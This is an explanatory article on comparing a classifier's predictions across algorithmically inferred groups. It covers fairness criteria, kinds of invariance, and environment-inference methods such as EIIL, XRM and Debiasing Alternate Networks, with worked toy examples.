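# Comparing predictions across inferred groups: a measure of invariance and its misuse as a measure of fairness

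## What is being compared, and why use groups that nobody labelled?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. One common way to examine a classifier is to compare its predictions across groups of cases. Usually the groups come from recorded information, such as the sex given on an application form or the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The comparison can also use *inferred groups*, which an algorithm finds in the data without anyone specifying what should distinguish them.

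Fairness researchers make this comparison to check whether a system treats groups of people differently. Invariance researchers make it to check whether a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. The arithmetic is the same, so a result about unreliable features is easy to mistake for one about fair treatment.

### A gap worked out by hand

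In a hypothetical example, a model predicts whether each of ten loan applicants will repay, and an algorithm splits the applicants into two groups. The bank lends to all ten regardless of the predictions, so it later learns who repaid.

| Applicant | Inferred group | Model predicts repayment | Repaid | Sex on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | woman |
| 2 | 1 | yes | yes | man |
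| 3 | 1 | yes | yes | man |
| 4 | 1 | yes | no | man |
| 5 | 1 | no | no | woman |
| 6 | 2 | yes | yes | woman |
| 7 | 2 | no | yes | woman |
| 8 | 2 | no | no | man |
| 9 | 2 | no | no | man |
| 10 | 2 | no | no | man |

The model predicts "yes" for four of the five applicants in group 1 and for one of the five in group 2. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction (1 means yes), $G$ for the inferred group, and read the upright bar as "among those with". Then

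$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=2) = \tfrac{4}{5} - \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.6.$$

This difference is the *inferred-group gap*. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two rates match. Many writers drop the sign, which loses little information here because the algorithm numbers the groups arbitrarily. With so few people, one changed prediction would move the gap by 0.2.

We can repeat the last step among applicants with the same true outcome. Among those who repaid, the model predicted yes for three out of three in group 1 and one out of two in group 2. Among those who did not repay, it predicted yes for one out of two in group 1 and none out of three in group 2. The *class-conditional gap* is 0.5 for each outcome.

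"Disagreement" here refers to such a gap between groups in one model's predictions, not to two models giving different answers about the same applicant. Two models could each approve half of group 1 and half of group 2, so that both have a gap of zero, and still approve entirely different people.

### The fairness criteria and the words from invariance research

Nothing in the subtraction depends on where the groups came from. Put a *protected attribute* $A$ in place of $G$, meaning a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which law or morality restricts discrimination, and a gap of zero becomes *demographic parity*:

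$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

In the table, the model predicts yes for two of four women and three of six men, so demographic parity holds exactly for sex, with a gap of 0. The same ten predictions give a gap of 0.6 between the inferred groups. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) also uses the example of a bank, which wants about equal shares of Black and White applicants to receive loans. The bank can check this easily if it knows each applicant's race, but otherwise it is hard to check.

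The *base rate* of a group is the share whose true label $Y$ is positive, $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$. Three of the four women repaid and two of the six men, so the base rates are 0.75 and about 0.33. Demographic parity takes no notice of this difference. *Equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people with the same outcome:

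$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

For $y=1$ this requires equal true-positive rates, and for $y=0$ equal false-positive rates. The predictions in the table meet neither requirement. The model correctly predicts repayment for two of the three women who repaid and for both of the men who did. It wrongly predicts repayment for one of the four men who defaulted, but not for the one woman who did.

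*Calibration within groups* starts from the prediction and looks at the outcome. If the model gives each applicant a score $S$, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=1) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

For example, if eight in ten women with a score of 0.8 repay, then eight in ten men with that score do too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a slightly stricter definition, which also requires that shared rate to equal the score. For yes/no predictions, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) compares repayment rates among people who received a yes prediction. In the table, two out of two such women and two out of three such men repaid, so this criterion fails as well.

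Two more terms come from research on invariance. An *environment* is a subset or source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X, Y \mid E=e)$, such as photographs taken in one country. A *spurious feature* $Z$ correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, so $P(Y=1 \mid Z=z, E=e)$ can change with $e$. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which a model has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in deserts, so the model can do well in training by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country have a green background and 90% of those from another do, this variation suggests that the background is not what makes the animal a cow.

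That clue exists only if the link varies between the environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that the method succeeds only if spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relationships that matter to the task stay fixed.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

To call a model invariant to some factor $Z$ is to make one of at least three claims about its predictions $f(X)$.

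*Marginal invariance* means that the predictions have the same distribution for every value of $Z$, written $f(X) \perp Z$. When $Z$ is a protected attribute, this is demographic parity. When $Z$ is the inferred group, a yes/no model satisfies marginal invariance exactly when the inferred-group gap is zero. The condition is stricter for a model that outputs scores, because two groups can have equal approval rates at one cut-off but quite different scores above and below it.

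*Class-conditional invariance* means that, among cases with the same label, the predictions have the same distribution in every group, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. When the group $Z$ is a protected attribute, this condition is called equalized odds.

These two claims usually exclude each other. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, $u$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate of a group. Its overall rate of positive predictions is $t\pi + u(1-\pi)$. If $t$ and $u$ are equal in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's leaves

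$$(t-u)(\pi_1 - \pi_2).$$

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if $t=u$, in which case the model is equally likely to predict yes whether the true answer is yes or no. With base rates of 0.75 and 0.33, as for the women and men above, a model with $t=0.9$ and $u=0.1$ in both groups is equally accurate for both, and this produces a gap of about a third.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, make the same distinction for a model's internal representation of each case and measure the effect of enforcing each version in training. On the Dutch tabular benchmark, an ordinary model had a demographic parity gap of 0.30 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.05. Enforcing marginal invariance cut the parity gap to 0.01 but raised the equalized-odds gap to 0.31. Enforcing class-conditional invariance gave gaps of 0.27 and 0.03, respectively.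 Both of the resulting models could be described as invariant, even though one has a small parity gap and a large equalized-odds gap and the other has the reverse.

*Counterfactual invariance* concerns single cases. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$ and all else stayed fixed, and they require

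$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For example, a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same output when "tasty Mexican food" is changed to "tasty Indian food". When $Z$ is a protected attribute, this condition is called counterfactual fairness.

A tester can edit a sentence and run the model again, but nobody can do this with a person's race, and it is not even clear what the edit would be. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court is assessing. Would a White Bob be someone born to White parents, or someone whose parents were themselves born to White parents? Would he have grown up in the same neighbourhood, with the same schooling? They leave these questions open, as does the literature they review.

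Even when the change is well defined, the data contain only one version of each case, so a gap computed from them cannot establish whether a model is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions about how the data arose, a counterfactually invariant model must also satisfy marginal or class-conditional invariance, depending on the causal structure. But a model can pass the test for that condition on observed data and still change its answer when $Z$ changes.

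*Invariant Risk Minimization* uses "invariant" in a different sense. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi(X)$ of the input whose relation to the label is stable, which for common loss functions means that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h, E=e]$ is the same in every environment. This condition concerns labels given the representation, much as calibration concerns outcomes given the score, so the distribution of predictions can still differ between environments. It may well have to differ, since a feature that causes the label can be more common in one environment than in another. A model can therefore be invariant in this sense and have a large gap.

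### Recorded, proxy-inferred and discovered groups

*Recorded groups* come from a field in the data, such as the last column of the table. The field may contain errors, but its intended meaning is clear.

*Proxy inference* predicts a named attribute that is missing. According to *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022), Meta measured racial fairness by predicting race from US postal codes and census data. The same paper shows that such measurements can be far off. On records from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, the disparity between races was 0.02 when a model guessed race from surnames, but above 0.10 with the true values.

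*Discovered groups* are not defined by a named attribute. An algorithm may form them by clustering similar cases or by looking for a split along which an existing model behaves inconsistently. Either way, a person has to work out afterwards what the members of each group have in common, if anything.

In principle, researchers can check a proxy for ethnicity by counting its wrong guesses for people whose ethnicity is on record. Discovered groups have no such error rate. In the table above, each inferred group holds two women and three men, but it would be odd to call this a poor guess at sex, because the algorithm was not trying to predict sex. The literature sometimes groups the two together. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), places both under "proxy fairness" but treats them as separate types, one using specific substitutes for demographic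 data and the other using unspecified or automatically inferred attributes.

### Why anyone uses discovered groups

One reason to use inferred groups is that the demographic data are missing. The law restricts collecting such data in some settings, and companies often avoid it even where no law restricts it, partly for fear of bad press. People also decline to answer. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 14% for the share of teenage Meta users who make their complete profiles available. Fabris and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which most of the practitioners who responded said that tools for auditing fairness without individual demographic data would be very useful. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) built such a tool and tried it on a system that scored students for the risk of an improper grant. They compared the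 rate of "high risk" classifications between clusters of students.

The other reason is that nobody knows which feature to worry about. A hospital may know the device, department and annotators for each scan, but not which of these the model relies on. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) gives this as one motive for inferring environments; another is that labels may be hard to obtain or private. The usual demographic categories can also be the wrong ones. Age is of little use in a dataset of students who are nearly all the same age, and Wang and colleagues point out that dialect may matter more than any standard category in an audit of software that flags toxic comments.

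A search for an unknown feature needs some cases in which the feature or the label occurs without the other. *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) uses chairs as an example. If every chair in the data is red, redness works perfectly well for identifying chairs. A model can learn that backs and legs are the better guide only if the data include a minority of chairs in other colours. Discovering groups is an attempt to separate that minority from the rest of the data.

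The two motives call for different kinds of groups. An auditor without data on ethnicity wants groups that can stand in for ethnicity. A researcher looking for a hidden shortcut wants groups in which the shortcut works differently, and their members need not be people. When Creager and colleagues applied their method to composite pictures of birds, one group held mostly birds on a matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) and the other held mostly birds on a mismatched background. Ahmed and colleagues split coloured digits, and objects pasted onto scenes, in a similar way. They then penalised the model during training whenever its average predictions for the same class differed between the groups. This penalty, a class-conditional gap used as a training signal, was meant to make the model rely less on colour and scenery.

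## How does an algorithm find the groups?

Ten cases can be split into two non-empty groups in 511 ways, most of them meaningless. An algorithm that discovers groups therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. Clustering groups cases by similarity, but the three methods described here select a split on which a classifier behaves differently between the two groups.

### Environment inference: looking for groups that break a model

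Creager and colleagues split the bird pictures using a method called Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). It takes the labeled training cases, a loss function that measures how wrong a prediction is, and a *reference model* already trained in the ordinary way to minimize the average loss. The reference model stays fixed during the search for groups.

Invariant Risk Minimization starts with known environments and searches for a representation that has the same relation to the label in all of them. Creager and colleagues instead start with a model and search for two environments where that relation differs most.

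They score a candidate split with the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed for training. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the reference model gives to a positive label for case $i$, and $s_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ for the same output as log-odds. Now multiply every $s_i$ by a number $w$, which starts at 1. Raising $w$ makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts. For the usual logarithmic loss, the loss on case $i$ then changes at the rate

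$$d_i = (p_i - y_i)\,s_i.$$

If $d_i$ is negative, more confidence would have reduced the loss on that case, and if it is positive, less confidence would have. When the $d_i$ in a group add up to zero, no small rescaling improves the model on that group. A large negative total means that the model is underconfident for the group as a whole, and a large positive total means that it is overconfident.

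Nobody can try every split of 50,000 cases. EIIL therefore gives each case a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment, with $1-q_i$ left for the second, and looks for the values that maximise

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i d_i\right| + \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-q_i)\, d_i\right|.$$

The probabilities start at random values, and an optimiser adjusts them in small steps, 10,000 for a dataset of coloured digits and 20,000 for the birds. A weighted coin toss then assigns each case to a group, so a case with $q_i = 0.97$ almost always lands in the first group. Finally, a new model trains from scratch with the two groups as its environments.

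The true label $y_i$ appears in $d_i$, so the split depends on the labels as well as the inputs. Two identical pictures with different labels can end up in different groups.

### The search on ten pictures

A hypothetical dataset has ten pictures of cows and camels, with "cow" as the positive label. The reference model uses only the background. It gives "cow" a probability of 0.8 when the background is grass and 0.2 when it is sand.

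| Pictures | Background | Animal | Probability of "cow" | $d_i$ for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | grass | cow | 0.8 | −0.28 |
| 5 | grass | camel | 0.8 | +1.11 |
| 6 to 9 | sand | camel | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| 10 | sand | cow | 0.2 | +1.11 |

The $d_i$ add up to zero over all ten pictures because the model's predictions are right on average (four in five of the grass pictures do show cows). The totals for the two environments are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, so the score is highest, at 0.44, when one environment has all the negative values and the other has all the positive values.

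The search reaches this grouping from almost any starting point. Suppose the random start gives the first environment a slightly negative total. Moving more of pictures 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 into that environment, and more of pictures 5 and 10 out of it, makes the total more negative and raises the score, so every later step continues in the same direction.

Group 1 ends up with the eight pictures in which the animal matches its usual background. Group 2 has the camel on grass and the cow on sand. This particular model gets both wrong, though they share neither an animal nor a background.

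### The group sufficiency gap

Creager and colleagues explain why the search tends towards such a split with a second quantity, the *group sufficiency gap*. For a score $S$ and two groups it is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, G=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, G=2]\,\big|\,\Big].$$

The measure is the size of the difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels at a given score, averaged over all scores. It is 0 when the rates are equal at every score, and it cannot exceed 1.

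Among the grass pictures, all those in group 1 show cows and none in group 2 do, a difference of 1. The reverse is true of the sand pictures, so the size of the difference is again 1, and the gap is therefore 1. A less contrived split gives a smaller gap. If one photographer had taken pictures 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 and another had taken the rest, the differences would be 0.5 and 0.33, and the gap about 0.42.

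Creager and colleagues proved that the result holds beyond this example, for a yes/no label $y$ and a yes/no spurious feature $z$. If a model's score depends only on $z$, then splitting the cases by whether $z$ agrees with $y$ brings the group sufficiency gap to its maximum of 1. This happens because $z$ and whether it matches $y$ together determine $y$, so at each score, one group contains only positive cases and the other only negative ones.

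The coloured-digits dataset, in which colour is the spurious feature, comes with two ready-made environments. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. For a model that uses only colour, these environments have a sufficiency gap of 0.1, compared with 1 for the agreement split. The inferred groups can therefore reveal a model's reliance on colour much more clearly than groups that people designed for the purpose.

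The name comes from fairness research, but the formula has changed on the way. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, defined a sufficiency gap for a recorded attribute $A$, such as race:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X), A]\,\big|\,\Big].$$

This compares each group with everyone pooled together, and a small group counts for little. On the ten pictures, the agreement split has a gap of 0.32 by this formula. (Readers who go to the EIIL paper should also know that it once prints its own formula without the inner absolute value. The bars are needed, since otherwise the +1 for grass and the −1 for sand would cancel.)

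Liu and colleagues also proved that their gap is at most a constant times the square root of the model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of the best possible score based on both the features and the group. Ordinary training should therefore keep the gap small if it brings the loss close to that of the best score. The theorem still allows the large gap that the search looks for, because the agreement groups are built from the labels. A score that used both the background and the group would classify every animal correctly, and the reference model's loss is far higher than that score's. Sex or race rarely reveals the label this way.

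However, several splits can have equally large sufficiency gaps, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge. If one group contains all five cows and the other all five camels, the groups again differ by 1 among both the grass pictures and the sand pictures. This split therefore also reaches the maximum, although it only reproduces the labels. In the ten-picture example, the penalty that EIIL actually maximises does distinguish the two splits. The $d_i$ of the cows add up to zero, as do those of the camels, so the split by label scores zero.

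Both criteria differ from the inferred-group gap. For the agreement split, the model predicts "cow" for four of the eight pictures in group 1 and one of the two in group 2, so the gap is 0. For the split by label, the gap is 0.6.

### A different reference model gives different groups

If the reference model for the ten pictures recognised the animals by their shape and was right every time, every $d_i$ would be negative. The two totals would add up to the same sum however the pictures were divided, so no split would score better than any other. The optimiser would have no direction to move in, and the coin tosses would produce groups from the random numbers that the search started with.

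Creager and colleagues studied this dependence on the coloured digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the standard version, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Shape then predicts the label 75% of the time and colour about 85%, so an ordinary model learns colour, and the search separates the digits roughly as the theorem describes. The researchers then varied the share of wrong labels. Above 20%, models trained on the inferred groups did at least as well as models trained on the ready-made environments. Between 10% and 20%, they did worse than those models but better than ordinarily trained ones. Below 10%, the method failed because shape predicted the label better than colour, so the reference model learned shape.

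The theorem applies to whichever feature the reference model uses, so in that last case the groups should separate digits whose label fits their shape from digits whose label is wrong. Training for invariance across those groups encourages a learner to discard shape, the feature it should keep. When Creager and colleagues supplied a hand-written reference model that used only colour, the method worked well at every noise level. In a simulated regression task, too, the groups were useful only when the reference model relied heavily on the spurious feature.

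A good reference model for this purpose is therefore a bad classifier, specifically because it relies on a shortcut. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) presents the principle behind the method as taking advantage of ordinary training's tendency to pick up shortcuts. But someone who does not know what the shortcut is cannot easily check that the reference model has learned it.

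In one experiment on detecting toxic online comments, the inferred groups turned out to match the known labels. The researchers were concerned about poor accuracy on comments that mention certain identities. For speed, they put the reference model's errors in one group and its correct answers in the other. They chose the reference model's settings by the final accuracy on the worst-served identity group in a validation set. The chosen settings produced a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same answer. Its errors are exactly the comments of the other class, so the "inferred environments" were the toxic comments and the non-toxic ones. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the improvement did not come from discovering an unlabelled group.

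### Cross-risk minimisation: looking for mistakes on held-out cases

A large network that trains on the bird pictures for long enough classifies them all correctly, including the few birds on the wrong background, because it can memorise them. Its errors then no longer identify the mismatched pictures. Creager and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping their reference model after one pass through the data, and found that longer training worked less well.

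In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) object that earlier methods of discovering groups were meant to work without people marking the groups, but choosing when to stop training takes validation data with the groups already marked. They report that these methods reach a worst-group accuracy on the birds of 79% with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without it.

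Their alternative, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), uses labelled training and validation cases but no information about groups. It trains two classifiers, called twins. It assigns each training case to one twin by coin toss, and the other twin never trains on that case. So even if one twin memorises a case, the other can still misclassify it.

This alone is not enough. A twin trained in the ordinary way would get perhaps half of the mismatched birds right, and a split by mistakes would spread them over both groups. XRM therefore makes the twins worse. At each training step, it looks at the class that the held-out twin considers most likely for a case, and at the probability $p$ that this twin gives to that class. It then replaces the case's label with that class, with probability

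$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p-1$. Suppose that picture 5, the camel on grass, belongs to the first twin's half, and that the second twin gives it a probability of 0.8 of being a cow. The label changes to "cow" with probability 0.6, after which the first twin trains on the picture as a cow and has one reason fewer to look at anything but the grass. If the held-out twin agrees with the label, the replacement changes nothing. At the start of training the predictions are close to guesses, $p$ is near $1/n$, and few labels change.

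Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Each twin minimises its ordinary classification loss, weighted to balance the classes, on labels that increasingly reflect the shortcut. No part of the objective measures the quality of a split. To choose between training settings, Pezeshki and colleagues take the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end. They reason that each changed label is a confident mistake on held-out data, and so a sign that the twin relies on a spurious feature.

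After training the twins, XRM uses their predictions and the original labels to sort cases into two environments. A case goes into the "mistake" environment if either twin misclassifies it, and into the other if both get it right. The rule needs only the twins and a label, so it also works on validation cases. XRM then forms one group for each combination of label and environment, which makes four groups for a task with two classes.

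In the bird images, the two smallest categories, those with a mismatched background, ended up in the mistake environments, and almost all the label changes happened there. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs with no marked environments. The planes that the twins classified correctly there were mostly in blue sky, and the correctly classified deer were mostly in green landscapes. The misclassified images were less typical.

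A confident mistake on a held-out case can have other causes, though. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, an earlier method that also trains two networks on separate halves of the data but treats such mistakes as a sign that the label is wrong. If a dataset has labelling errors, the mistake environment may well contain mislabelled cases alongside the cases XRM is meant to find. XRM also assumes that the quickest feature to learn is the one to distrust, which the pooled data cannot confirm. It is a separate question whether groups found this way lead to reliable invariance.

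### Debiasing Alternate Networks: training a network to propose the split

EIIL stores one probability for each training case, and XRM infers the groups from classification mistakes. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, instead train a second network, the *discoverer*, to assign the groups. It takes an image and outputs the probability that the image belongs to the first of two groups. The discoverer has the same architecture as the classifier under examination but shares no parameters with it. If the aim is only to examine an existing classifier, the method's inputs are that classifier, which stays fixed, and its labelled training images.

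The discoverer searches for the split that most violates *equal opportunity*, the part of equalized odds that covers true-positive rates. Li and colleagues apply this criterion to each class in turn, which amounts to equalized odds when there are two classes. Their objective is therefore close to the class-conditional gap, but it uses probabilities instead of yes/no predictions.

For the images of one class, let $\bar{P}_1$ and $\bar{P}_2$ be the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer in each group, with each image weighted by its probability of belonging to that group. The discoverer minimises

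$$-\ln\left|\bar{P}_1 - \bar{P}_2\right|,$$

which makes the difference as large as possible. Imagine four photographs of women, for which a gender classifier gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 where the hair is long and 0.60 and 0.50 where it is short. A split by hair length has a difference of 0.375 and a loss of 0.98. A split with one long-haired and one short-haired woman in each group, 0.95 with 0.60 and 0.90 with 0.50, has a difference of 0.075 and a loss of 2.59. The discoverer would learn to sort by hair length, or by anything else visible in the images that separates the same photographs.

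There is a way to cheat. If every image goes into the first group, the average for the empty group counts as zero and the difference becomes very large. Li and colleagues block this with a second term,

$$-\ln\left(1 - |a_1 - a_2|\right),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of the images assigned to each group. It is zero for an even split and grows without limit as one group empties. The price is a preference for groups of equal size, which hidden groups often are not. In the ten-picture example, the split of eight against two would pay 0.92 on this term. Li and colleagues admit the trade-off, but in their experiments the term helped. For a classifier of hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour was 52.9% with the term and 38.5% without it.

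The two networks take turns training when the goal is to repair the classifier as well as examine it. The classifier trains for a step with extra weight on the group where it does worse, then the discoverer trains for a step against the updated classifier. The groups therefore change during training. Li and colleagues tracked these changes on digits with two coloured halves, where the left colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. Early on, the discoverer's groups matched both colour patterns with an accuracy of about 60% to 70%. As the classifier relied less on the colours, this accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance.

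Li and colleagues use this to criticise methods that infer groups once, from a model early in its training, since the classifier may pick up other shortcuts later. In the bird experiments, however, an early model gave the better groups. Both observations are probably right for their own data. A network learns to use the background almost at once, but if a dataset has several shortcuts, a model taken from one point in training may not reveal them all.

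In the celebrity photographs, the discoverer separated pictures of women by how much hair was visible, and it could put two pictures of the same woman in different groups. In pictures of rooms and buildings, it separated bedrooms by the size of the bed and restaurants by whether they were indoors or outdoors. The ordinary classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin beds and on outdoor restaurants. People inferred these descriptions from the images, with the help of maps that highlight which parts of a picture affected the discoverer's output. It is harder to say whether discovered groups generally have a meaning that people can name.

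### Different objectives and numbers of groups

The three methods could find different groups even if the classifier were held fixed. EIIL searches for groups in which the classifier's confidence is too high in some and too low in others. The discoverer searches for groups that differ in the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer, with a penalty for unequal group sizes. XRM trains two new classifiers to depend on a shortcut as much as possible, rather than examining an existing one.

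An algorithm can also choose groups that help a model fit, rather than groups that expose a bad fit, as EIIL does. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) does this for records of how physical or other systems change over time, where different records may follow somewhat different laws. It chooses the groups, or environments, together with the model's parameters to make the overall loss as small as possible.

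The same paper treats the number of environments as unknown, which is unusual. Creager and colleagues used two in their experiments, and Li and colleagues allow only two, leaving attributes with more values to later work. Two groups suit a single yes/no shortcut. If pictures differed in both background and time of day, and a model relied on both, each cue could be helpful or misleading. That gives four combinations, and any division into two groups would merge some of them.

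In tasks with more than two classes, Li and colleagues also let the discoverer split each class separately, so "group 1" has no common meaning across the dataset. It can contain both bedrooms with large beds and outdoor restaurants, and a gap computed over all the classes would compare mixtures of unrelated things.

An algorithm can also find groups without a separate reference model. *ProME* (2026) takes its groups from how a network's internal representation develops during training, whereas earlier methods relied on an auxiliary model or a clustering stage. This removes one choice, but the groups still come from a particular network, and a different training run could produce different ones.

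## What does the gap between inferred groups measure?

A hypothetical dataset of 100 pictures has the same proportions as the ten cows and camels above. It contains 40 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 40 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass, so the background matches the animal in 80% of the pictures of each animal. The label $Y$ is 1 for a cow, and the spurious feature $Z$ is 1 for grass.

Three models classify these pictures. A shape model recognises every animal. A background model predicts "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand, so it gets 80 pictures right. A constant model predicts "cow" every time and gets 50 right. Only the background model relies on $Z$, so a good measure of reliance should distinguish it from the other two.

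### Two groups, with and without the true label

For two inferred groups, the gap without its sign is

$$\Delta = \big|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=2)\big|.$$

This is the *marginal* gap, which uses all the cases whatever their true label. The class-conditional gap uses only the cases with one true label $y$:

$$\Delta_y = \big|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=2, Y=y)\big|.$$

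Suppose the groups separate pictures with matching backgrounds from those with mismatched ones, as environment inference tends to do. As with the ten pictures, the background model predicts "cow" for half of each group, so its marginal gap is 0 even though it uses only the background. Among the cows, it predicts "cow" for all 40 on grass and none of the 10 on sand, so its class-conditional gap is 1.

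Now suppose the groups separate grass from sand. The shape model predicts "cow" for 40 of the 50 grass pictures and 10 of the 50 sand pictures. Its marginal gap is 0.6 only because more of the cows are on grass.

The table gives both gaps for all three models. The class-conditional gap is the same for cows and camels here, so one number covers both.

| Model | Accuracy | Marginal gap, matching vs mismatched | Class-conditional gap, matching vs mismatched | Marginal gap, grass vs sand | Class-conditional gap, grass vs sand |
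|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Background | 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal gap is a poor guide with either split. It is 0 for every model when the pictures are split into matching and mismatched. When they are split into grass and sand, the gap is smallest for the constant model, and a developer could reduce the shape model's gap from 0.6 to 0 only by making it misclassify some animals.

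The background model's marginal gap is 0 because two differences cancel. Among cows, the model predicts "cow" more often in the matching group, a difference of +1. Among camels, it predicts "cow" less often there, a difference of −1. Half of each group are cows, so the marginal gap is the average of the two differences. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source software package, avoids this cancellation by taking the larger of the two absolute differences.

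The class-conditional gap does not depend on which of these two splits the algorithm found. A matching background is grass for cows and sand for camels, so within one label both splits divide the pictures the same way, and only the numbering of the groups can differ.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer this version. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, treat class-conditional invariance to a spurious feature as the condition for a model to be free of that feature. They assume that, given the label, the features that define the class are independent of the spurious one. In the example, this means cows look the same on grass as on sand. If the cows on sand stood further from the camera, a model that used only shape might recognise fewer of them, and so have a class-conditional gap without using the background.

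The class-conditional gap only partly fixes the problem in this example, because the constant model also scores 0. Neither gap means much without the model's accuracy. Intermediate cases are easier to interpret. A model that uses the background for a random half of the pictures and shape for the rest has an accuracy of 90% and a class-conditional gap of 0.5. In this case, the gap equals the share of pictures for which the model relies on the background. The model's marginal gap is still 0 between matching and mismatched pictures, and 0.8 between grass and sand.

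### Probabilities instead of yes/no predictions

Most classifiers first produce a probability $p(X)$ and then apply a cut-off. The marginal gap can use the probabilities directly:

$$\Delta_p = \big|\mathbb{E}[p(X) \mid G=1] - \mathbb{E}[p(X) \mid G=2]\big|.$$

A class-conditional version takes the same averages within one label, much as Li and colleagues do when they train their discoverer.

Using probabilities can change the result a lot. If the background model gives "cow" a probability of 0.8 on grass and 0.2 on sand, as the reference model did for the ten pictures, and the shape model is always certain, then $\Delta_p$ between grass and sand is 0.6 for both models. Each model's average probability matches the true share of cows on each background, so the gap must equal the difference in base rates, whichever features the model uses. The class-conditional version still differs between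 the two, at 0.6 for the background model and 0 for the shape model.

With yes/no predictions, the marginal gap also depends on the cut-off. The background model's gap between grass and sand is 1 at a cut-off of 0.5, but 0 at a cut-off of 0.9, because the model then never predicts "cow".

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) criticises both versions as measures of demographic parity, and its objections apply equally to inferred groups. In one example, a group of five has scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, while everyone in a group of six has 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so $\Delta_p$ is 0. At a cut-off of 0.5, however, the model gives positive predictions to one person in the group of five and everyone in the group of six, so the rates of positive predictions differ by 0.8.

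Another of their examples has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. The yes/no gap is 0 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.5 at a cut-off of 0.6. (The paper prints 0.67 for the higher cut-off, but its own formula gives 0.5.)

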